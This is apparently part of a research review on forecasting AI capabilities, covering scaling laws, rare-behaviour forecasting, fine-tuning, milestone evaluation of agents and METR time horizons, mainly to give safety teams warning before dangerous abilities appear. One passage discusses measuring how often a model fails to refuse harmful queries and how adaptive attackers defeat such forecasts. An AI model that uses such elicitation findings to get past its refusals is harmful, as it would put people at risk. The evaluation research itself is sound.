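They trained one series of models on code and another on code mixed with other text. The models had 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the smaller models in each series to forecast the success rate of the largest. The table gives the forecasts they made by fitting a separate curve to each question. When a question had too few successes to fit a curve, they used the loss on the correct answer to help estimate its success rate.

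| Test | Training text | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python programming) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval | Code and other text | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | Code and other text | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emoji) | Code and other text | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's headline result is the first forecast, which missed by 0.05 percent of the actual value. The other forecasts missed by 2 to 19 percent, which is still good for success rates this low.

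The forecasts covered only a small increase in compute, though. The largest model used for fitting had 1.5 billion parameters. Training tokens grew in proportion to size, so the target model used only about 2.6 times as much compute, which is seven months' growth at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI reports. On two of the tests, the target succeeded less than 0.4 percent of the time, and both models would probably have scored zero on an ordinary short test. The experiment is good evidence that success rates follow a trend even when they are too low for such a test to detect, but it doesn't establish that the trend continues until a model succeeds half the time.

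Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the examples in the prompt followed unusual rules. On five of them, success rose faster with model size than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models failed so completely, even with 100,000 attempts, that the shape of the curve was unclear.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have more than one way of solving a task. If a crude method improves slowly with size, while a better one starts out much worse but improves quickly, nearly all of a small model's successes will come from the crude method and reveal almost nothing about the one that eventually takes over. A formula with two such methods fitted the curves better, but the researchers fitted it after seeing the results and did not use it to forecast. They also showed that the number of steps in a task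 cannot explain the acceleration, because the hardest step eventually slows progress.

PassUntil works only on tests that can't be passed by guessing. On a four-option question, a random answer is correct a quarter of the time, and extra samples only measure that rate more precisely. The method therefore can't help predict the MMLU scores that stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to a threshold.

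### The GPT-4 coding forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. The company used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems. It fitted a power law to the logarithm of the success rate, averaged over problems:

−average log(success rate) = α / C^k

C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. A problem that a model never solves would make the left side infinite, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts.

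OpenAI registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training and used only information available before training began. This answers the objection that researchers can always find a smooth metric afterwards. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI published a graph for, was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

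At fivefold growth a year, compute takes more than four years to grow a thousandfold. That would be enough time to prepare almost any safeguard. But the small models could already solve these problems now and then, and a newly dangerous ability may be more like the 15 problems that OpenAI left out. The forecast also depends on building the small models with the same methods as the large one, and those methods may not exist four years before the large model is built.

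OpenAI acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, models had scored worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do badly.

Later experiments with public models could not forecast as far ahead. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar law to Pythia models on 128 of the GSM8K math problems. The models were scored by pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Forecasts for the largest model became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute, or about a thirtieth when k was 10,000.

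The researchers also tried a formula that predicts success from the probability a model assigns to a correct worked solution. Even when they fitted it only to models with about 1/100,000 of the largest model's compute, its constants hardly changed. That is encouraging for long-range forecasts, but the predictions were no more accurate overall. A forecaster would also have to predict the probability that a model not yet trained will assign to the solution.

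Krajewski and colleagues, the Apple team that fitted scores directly to compute, found that success on HumanEval rose more steeply with the number of attempts in models trained with more compute. Their formula for this relationship had an average error of under 3 percentage points on runs not used to fit it. If the same holds for a dangerous task, a tester who measures how much retries help a small model will underestimate how much they help a successor trained with more compute.

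### Rare behavior in a finished model

Repeated sampling can also show what one model will do when many people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behavior. This probability is tiny for most queries, but it may be large for the worst of a million queries.

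They found that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability tends to fall as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 gets a harmful answer 0.001 percent of the time and the worst in 1,000 gets one 0.1 percent of the time. The negative logarithm has fallen 40 percent, from 11.5 to 6.9. If it falls by 40 percent with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will get a harmful answer 1.6 percent of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 8 percent of the time.

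Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in a small test set. They used 900 queries, on topics such as how to make dangerous chemicals, to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, because that is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

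This forecast can warn a developer after a model is tested but before it is widely released. It doesn't predict what the next model will do, and much of what it measures is how often the model fails to refuse questions it may already know how to answer. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users' queries would resemble the test queries. If attackers learn from their failures, that assumption would be wrong and the forecast would probably be too low.

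### Fine-tuning a model that scores at chance

On multiple-choice tests, where repeated sampling doesn't help, a forecaster can train the failing models on the task itself. Snell and colleagues did this with checkpoints saved during the training of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, which means the elbow moved toward weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved it further. Models of different sizes shifted by the same amount if their pretraining loss was the same.

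Snell and colleagues describe a score with a flat line and a rising line that meet at the elbow:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the elbow, and E is the loss at the elbow. They then let E depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples, using what they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives a forecast of when a model will succeed without fine-tuning. The table illustrates this with the made-up values k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.8.

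| Number of examples (D) | Loss at the elbow |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 2.26 |
| 5, in the prompt only | 1.96 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.2 could find the first three elbows by fine-tuning its earlier checkpoints. It could not observe the last elbow, because all its models still fail with five examples in the prompt, but it could use the curve to predict that elbow at a loss of 1.96.

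The researchers tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, nearly all of which scored at chance without fine-tuning, and checked its forecasts against the larger models. The predicted loss at the elbow was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests, and much closer on some. An error of 0.1 would still matter to a safety team, since it made the safeguards 11 months late in the earlier loss-threshold example.

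Snell and colleagues tested how early the method works by repeating the forecasts without the later checkpoints. On MMLU, they could predict the elbow from models with 1/4.3 of the compute of the first model to pass it. The fraction was 1/3.9 for GSM8K, 1/2.3 for CoLA and 1/1.9 for CommonsenseQA, so the warning would come roughly 5 to 11 months of compute growth ahead. The GSM8K result is somewhat uncertain because one forecast failed even though another using less compute succeeded.

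They also tried APPS, a programming test on which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of problems. Fine-tuning moved the elbow here too. The law predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no larger Llama 2 model existed to check this against. The predicted elbow was about 0.15 below the 70-billion model's loss. An error of 0.1 would have counted as a success on the other tests, but here it would be two-thirds of that distance.

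Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues caution that the method might work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. They also tested only transformers that differed mainly in size and amount of training data.

A fine-tuned model that succeeds may also be a hazard itself. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, outsiders can fine-tune it and get the ability immediately. For that developer, the elbow after fine-tuning matters most, and the model may already be past it.

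### Giving the model part of the answer

A newer method gets a similar signal without changing the model's parameters. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, models receive the first part of a worked solution, a solution with some words hidden, or help from a stronger "teacher" model in choosing each token. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without it. The researchers fit one S-shaped curve to compute and help together, treating a given amount of help as equivalent to a given multiple of compute. They then use the curve to forecast how a large model will score with no help.

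One forecast used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousandfold extrapolation that goes far beyond what Snell and colleagues achieved with fine-tuning. The small models scored 2 percent or less without help. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9 percent, while a standard scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low.

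The average error was 10.2 points with one training run per model size, and 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over several runs with different random seeds for most sizes. Their main results exclude any combination of test and model family on which every model scored zero without help. That makes sense for comparing forecasting methods, but it leaves open how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

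*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to software agents. Models straight out of pretraining almost always fail software tasks because they cannot operate the tools. The NVIDIA team took successful runs by stronger agents and found the step at which the code first passed its tests. They then gave each of ten pretrained models everything up to that step and let it try to finish. The models' ranking by success in up to 16 tries was almost the same as their ranking by score after post-training, with a correlation of 0.988.

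This method predicts which model will be better, but not how good it will be. It also needs a successful run from a stronger agent, so it suits a developer who is catching up with others. The first developer to approach an ability has no such run. Hints don't require a stronger agent, because a person can write the worked solution. The teacher in the GSM8K forecast was a model with only 8 billion parameters that had the solution in its prompt.

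### Dangerous tasks

For some dangerous abilities, the worked solutions used for fine-tuning would themselves be dangerous. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, the smallest useful fine-tuning sets often had a few hundred examples. If those examples were good plans for a biological attack, both the set and a model trained on it would need strong protection against theft. A developer could use harmless laboratory tasks instead, but would then have to guess how the forecast for those tasks relates to the dangerous ability.

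The problem with repeated sampling is its cost. *Hinted Scaling Laws* estimates that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated network that an agent tries to break into, costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. The 3,000 attempts needed to detect a 0.1 percent success rate would cost $9 million to $15 million. Ten attempts would cost at most $50,000, but a model with a 26 percent success rate would have a 5 percent chance of failing all ten.

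Testers can avoid many full runs by dividing a long task into milestones. The agent starts from a prepared state at each milestone, and the testers multiply the success rates. If an agent passes each of four milestones 10 percent of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.01 percent. Testers could make this estimate with a few hundred short attempts, whereas they would need about 30,000 full runs to be fairly sure of seeing one success.

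*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with the results of full runs on ten tasks, using 100 runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone. The estimates were accurate when a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When any correct final answer counted, the estimates were too low on seven of the ten tasks, by more than their margins of error, because agents reached the answer by routes that the milestones did not include. The researchers chose tasks for their fixed sequence of steps, so the error could well be larger on tasks with many possible routes, such as breaking into a network.

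Højmark and colleagues found a worse error in a method that uses expert help. The agent proposes several next actions, ranked by how likely the model considers them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the action ranked i divides the estimated success rate by i × (i + 1), so even picking the model's first choice halves the estimate. An agent that completed a 20-step task using only its first choices would get an estimated success rate of about one in a million. Both methods tend to underestimate what a model can do, which gives evaluators false reassurance.

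Complete failure at every milestone is also weaker evidence than it looks if the agent can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a test in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. The answer was 185 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

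An agent that saves its files and returns to them is closer to the second case. Even the figure of 10 assumes that the agent has no other route to the goal and that each milestone is at least as hard in real use as it is from the testers' prepared starting point.

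## Scaling laws fitted across many released models

Many outside researchers lack the money and access to sample thousands of answers or fine-tune old checkpoints, but anyone can look up the test scores of released models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used such scores to predict harder abilities without training any models. They call the result an observational scaling law because it comes from models that other people built.

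Most open model families come in only three to five sizes, too few to trace a steep curve. Pooling many families fills the gaps, but training compute then stops being a good measure of scale. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used about 17 times as much training compute as Microsoft's Phi-2. It scored 31 percent on MMLU, and Phi-2 scored 58. (Phi-2's compute figure leaves out the cost of generating its synthetic training text.)

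### A common scale for different families

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. Base models are models that have been pretrained but not trained further.

Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so a few numbers can summarize all eight scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97 percent. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general ability, the second as reasoning (mainly mathematics and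 code) and the third as programming.

Within each family, the components rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

S is a component, C is training compute, and θ and ν are constants that differ between families. A family that makes better use of its compute reaches a given S sooner. The last step is to fit a single S-shaped curve, shared by all families, from the components to the task of interest:

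success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

The β's and α are constants fitted for that task. The researchers convert each model's position on the curve into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it, which makes the graphs easier to read.

### Predicting tasks that had seemed to jump

The researchers tried this on tasks from Wei and colleagues' 2022 catalogue. For unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² operations), then predicted the scores of the other 30. Three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication were too easy at that cutoff, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that amount and removed GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from the standard tests.

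All four abilities followed smooth S-curves, and the predictions were much better than those based on training compute. Some of the models used in the fit scored barely above chance. The method also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would improve stronger models' GSM8K scores. Testers could use such predictions to identify techniques that have little effect on today's model but will matter for a later one.

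Ruan and colleagues tested their predictions for agents on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require many actions in a row. They accurately predicted GPT-4's overall scores from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and programming ability was especially important. The evidence is thin because GPT-4 was the only model they held out on AgentBoard. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low, which is more dangerous for a safety team than predictions that are too high.

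In May 2024 the researchers published their fitted formulas and promised to check them on future models, which is a stronger test than holding out old ones. By September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas predicted the new models' scores well on the four tasks from the catalogue. They were less accurate for GSM8K with ordinary prompting, but still more accurate than predictions from compute.

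The formulas also imply how quickly each ability grows. The table shows the increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute that takes a model from 1 to 50 percent, and how long that would take if this compute grew fivefold a year.

| Task | Increase in compute | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 200 times | 39 months |
| Two-digit multiplication | 120 times | 36 months |
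| Questions in Persian | 96 times | 34 months |
| Three-digit subtraction | 7 times | 14 months |

The real times would probably be shorter, because newer families often get more ability from the same compute.

### The new model's own scores

Ruan and colleagues needed Llama 3.1's scores on standard tests to predict how well it would unscramble words. Their successful predictions show that cheap tests can predict a model's performance on another test once the model exists, but not that anyone could have predicted Llama 3.1's performance before it was trained.

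That can still save time. If researchers had already run their trials on planning biological attacks with a range of older models, they could have estimated GPT-4's result from its standard benchmark scores within days of its release, instead of waiting almost a year. They might not need many older models. In a test on GSM8K, Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 carefully chosen models as from all 47, although randomly chosen models worked much worse.

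A longer warning requires forecasting the components themselves. A developer could extend its own model family's line to more compute, but the line may not hold for a successor with a new design or better data. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out that this approach ignores progress between families and would therefore underestimate future scores.

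### The best score at a given compute

A curve through the average model can also mislead a safety team, because the strongest models are the most likely to be dangerous. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score exceeded by only 2 percent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute. The team used about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that it tested itself, most of them post-trained.

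Their fitting method penalizes a curve 49 times as heavily for being one point below a score as for being one point above it, which pushes the curve toward the top of the data. They did not use the highest score itself because a single unusual model could determine it. For example, Benchmaxx, a model with about 1 billion parameters, scored 48 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next-best model built from the same base scored 8 percent.

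At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary is 83 percent on an instruction-following test, 54 percent on the hard mathematics problems and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To test whether such boundaries hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models above the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2 percent.

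An error of 2 points is less reassuring than it sounds, because it could mean that 4 percent of new models exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended. The measure also doesn't include how far they exceed it. The error averaged 2.2 points over all six tests, but a flat line fitted without using compute had an error of only 3.6. The check also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods. It is fairly good evidence that the boundary is stable from one quarter to the next, but no evidence about models larger than any in the data.

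The boundary was least stable for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on the hard problems rose from 3 percent at the start of their data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Newer models of that size often train on more text, so part of the rise probably comes from extra compute. Even so, a developer who decided from the early results that models of this size were too small to need testing for some ability could have been badly wrong.

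Public data also lag behind the frontier. The largest training runs have probably used more than a hundred times the compute in Zhang and colleagues' example. Zhang and colleagues found that an S-curve also fits the GPQA scores of closed models whose compute is known, but most frontier developers no longer publish how much compute they use. Unlike outside forecasters, developers could add their private models to the fit.

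### Training for the type of test

Newer models may score higher partly because their training prepared them for the kind of question on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from cheating because the training data need not include the actual test questions. A developer might add multiple-choice exercises to the pretraining text, or choose the text that gives the best benchmark scores.

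One study compared 56 base models trained before and after November 2023. With equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Fine-tuning every model on the same exercises almost eliminated these differences, and fine-tuning only some of the older models recreated a gap of similar size. Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU seems to come from being better at multiple-choice questions, since the lead also vanished when the same knowledge was tested in a different format.

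This is a problem for observational scaling laws because their inputs include MMLU and GSM8K. Suppose a forecaster has used older models to relate standard scores to skill at planning laboratory work. A new model family trained on multiple-choice questions will score higher on the standard tests, so the formula will predict better laboratory planning, which is a false alarm if that skill has not changed. The opposite error is possible if the dangerous skill is itself tested with multiple-choice questions, because an older model may have the relevant knowledge but score poorly because it fails to use the format.

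Fine-tuning every model on the same practice examples before testing reduces both errors, and it can reveal an ability earlier. On MMLU, the older models began to beat chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a 23rd of the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that difference equals almost two years of growth. This agrees with what Snell and colleagues found when they fine-tuned checkpoints, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not use the shift to forecast unseen models. Like Du and colleagues, they found that using a smoother metric, the Brier score, did not remove the jump on MMLU.

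### Forecasting agents from the calendar

Most frontier developers keep their training compute secret, so Pimpale and colleagues tried using release dates instead. A release date can reflect better algorithms as well as more compute, provided both continue to improve at about the same rate.

They compared six ways of predicting the best score available at a given time, using 38 models and six tests. Two methods predicted the score directly from compute or date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability and then used it to predict the score. That measure was either the first principal component or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

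| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method started from the date and used the principal component. But few frontier models were available to test it on, and some test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts made years ahead would be.

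To forecast agents' performance, Pimpale and colleagues used the Arena rating, which was available for almost all public frontier models. In February 2025 they forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. They expected agents with simple tools to reach 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified and agents with the best available tools and prompts to reach 87 percent. For Cybench, they forecast 55 and 66 percent, respectively.

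The strength of elicitation matters a great deal for lead time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the SWE-bench problems with the researchers' simple setup and 62 percent with the best public one. Their central forecast for reaching 90 percent was March 2026 with strong elicitation and January 2028 without it. A safety team that tested only with simple tools could therefore have predicted a date almost two years too late for this level of performance.

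The third forecast was for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. The central estimate for when AI would match human experts was December 2026, with a 95 percent range from August 2025 to May 2033. A developer would have had 22 months to prepare for the central date but only six for the early end of the range. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they left out models that spend more computation on reasoning.

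### Skills that the common tests miss

The three components explain 97 percent of the variation on eight particular tests, which is a much weaker claim than explaining 97 percent of what models can do. In Ruan and colleagues' data, StarCoderBase, a model trained on code, scored 32 percent on MMLU, half the score of the largest model in Meta's first LLaMA family. Yet it solved 34 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval, while the LLaMA model solved 23 percent. Without a programming test, the standard tests would probably have ranked the two models in the wrong order for programming ability.

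A dangerous skill could be missing from the standard tests in the same way. If a developer trained a model of modest general ability on a large collection of virology papers, the model's first component might barely change. Ruan and colleagues had a milder problem with a task of converting text from a phonetic alphabet. Their predictions did not quite follow the actual trend, and they suggest that the standard tests did not cover the relevant skill. Wei cites the same task as having a kink even in its loss.

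Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the first component is mostly a proxy for model size. Among 19 reasoning tasks, some pairs had a rank correlation of 0.93 and others only 0.11, so a single number describes some skills much better than others. Zhang and colleagues found that only the first of their components clearly rose with compute. A future model's compute may therefore help predict its general ability but reveal little about its particular strengths.

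Kearns proposes a model that separates size from ability and allows for errors in the test scores. When fitted to the lower 80 percent of scores on a new task, it predicted the top 20 percent with an average squared error of 1.16 (on a transformed scale), compared with 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over Ruan and colleagues was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from one task. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also tries to improve on earlier laws by allowing for systematic differences between model families. Neither change can provide information about skills the tests don't measure.

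The most direct remedy is to test many models on the dangerous skill itself, or at least to add related harmless tasks to the standard set. For a cyber ability, these tasks might include finding bugs in ordinary software.

### Before any model leaves the floor

If every model scores zero on a test, the scores can't determine the position or slope of an S-curve, because any curve that rises far enough to the right will fit them. When Ruan and colleagues extended their work to a newer set of tests, they left out two on which open models had not yet shown meaningful performance. Even for the questions in Persian, where a few models had scored above chance, the range of plausible predictions was wide.

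A single score above zero is not enough to estimate lead time. Suppose a developer's best model succeeds 1 percent of the time at a dangerous task, and the developer would worry at 50 percent. According to the earlier table, reaching that level would take 39 months if the ability grows like unscrambling words, but 14 months if it grows like three-digit subtraction. A developer that needs two years to prepare would be ready 15 months early in the first case and 10 months late in the second.

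Pooling models helps once some of them have begun to succeed, because a forecaster can estimate the slope from several families instead of waiting until one family has models of enough sizes. Like loss thresholds, pooling mostly benefits developers who are catching up with the frontier.

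## Changes in training method that pretraining curves do not capture

A curve of test scores against pretraining compute leaves out the work developers do after pretraining, which is now extensive. They train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and a program rewards the successes. They let it use more compute while answering, called inference compute. They also give it tools, such as a web browser, and connect it to a scaffold, software that carries out its actions and returns the results so that it can work through many steps. Any of these can raise a score without changing the model's pretraining compute or loss.

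### One base model, two scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually clear example of such a change. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a finished base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions, to produce R1-Zero. The score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. (An early summary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives the final score as 71.0 percent.) A graph of scores against pretraining compute would place the two models on the same vertical line, 62 points apart.

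At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked whether each answer was correct and in the right format, and gave it a reward r. The training method then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question except perhaps better formatting. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time produces at least one correct answer in 15 percent of groups of 16 answers, while a model that solves it 0.1 percent of the time does so in only 1.6 percent. Rare successes in a base model are worth measuring because reinforcement learning can build on them. A complete absence of successes is less reassuring than it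 seems, because practice on easier problems may enable the model to solve harder ones.

Part of the rise was a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The average answer length jumped too. Nobody could have predicted this by extending the earlier part of the curve. DeepSeek knew when to test again because it chose when to make the change, but outsiders had no notice.

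By a rough calculation, a forecast from pretraining could have missed badly. If AIME scores followed the formula that Apple's researchers fitted to compute, with the earlier example exponent of 0.3, going from 15.6 to 77.9 percent would take about 800 times the pretraining compute, or four years of fivefold annual growth.

This was a large gain on the kind of problem DeepSeek trained for. R1-Zero remained limited at writing and at answering general questions, and it sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, had a similar score, so other developers had already had some warning from a competitor's product.

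DeepSeek then used its reasoning models to train smaller ones. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1*, two of these, built on the open models Qwen and Llama, beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematics. Once developers publish a model's parameters, they cannot withdraw them if someone later invents a method like this.

### What a technique is worth in compute

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed improvements of this sort in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They covered tool use, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. To compare the techniques, they estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount.

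Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. If training compute grows fivefold a year, those gains are equivalent to more than one year and more than 22 months of growth, respectively. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training, so a developer that schedules its tests by training compute could make a year's progress without triggering a new test.

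The estimates are only a rough guide, because they come from a review of other people's results and the value of a technique varies a lot between tasks. They also don't show how much several techniques add when combined. But setup can clearly make a large difference, as with the scaffold that nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems.

### A jump and a steeper slope

People who think AI progress is predictable can reasonably reply that a new method may surprise forecasters once, but after that it has its own scaling curve. DeepSeek, for example, could save checkpoints during reinforcement learning and plot the score against training steps, as developers do with pretraining. Across many models and tests, the arrival of a new method might then appear as a change of slope rather than a sudden step.

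Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures of progress, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

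This supports the reply, because reasoning models did settle into a steady trend. But their trend line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so there was also a sudden jump. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data do not determine the future pace very precisely.

The step is barely visible in the scores that Epoch AI published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The table lists the best model on the index at each of four dates.

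| Best model | Date | Index score | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 5.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 13 |

Progress was fastest in the seven months when reasoning models arrived, and it stayed well above the old rate afterwards. The table has only four scores, each uncertain by several points, so it would be weak evidence by itself. Epoch AI fitted the whole series and estimated that progress accelerated by 90 percent, starting in April 2024.

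An index can also rise steadily while individual tests change quickly. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI models the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If ability rises by one unit a year, the model's chance of success on a question with a = 1 takes almost six years to rise from 5 to 95 percent, while on a question with a = 6 it takes one year. Someone worried about one dangerous task needs to know its a and b, which they cannot get from the trend in θ.

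A more basic objection to any claim of acceleration is that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating. A higher AI score usually means a better model, but a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. "90 percent faster" therefore describes the change in the index, which may not match the change in ability. A safety team can partly avoid the problem because it only needs to know when a score will cross a given threshold, but it still has to assume that the trend will stay linear on its chosen scale.

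### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses a more concrete scale. It times human experts on software tasks, then fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time the humans needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled every seven months since 2019.

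The pace then increased. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a possible doubling time of four months for 2024. In early 2026, a forum post called *METR Time Horizons* estimated from METR's revised task set that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, successive models would reach a month of full-time work (160 hours) in 26 months if the horizon doubled every seven months, but in 13 months if it doubled every 3.6.

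The same post predicted that the faster pace would be temporary and that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning was that a developer spending 1 percent of its compute on reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten and raise its total compute by only 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget, further increases have to come mostly from a larger budget.

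As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model might therefore be able to do a dangerous task every time even if the task is longer than its horizon.

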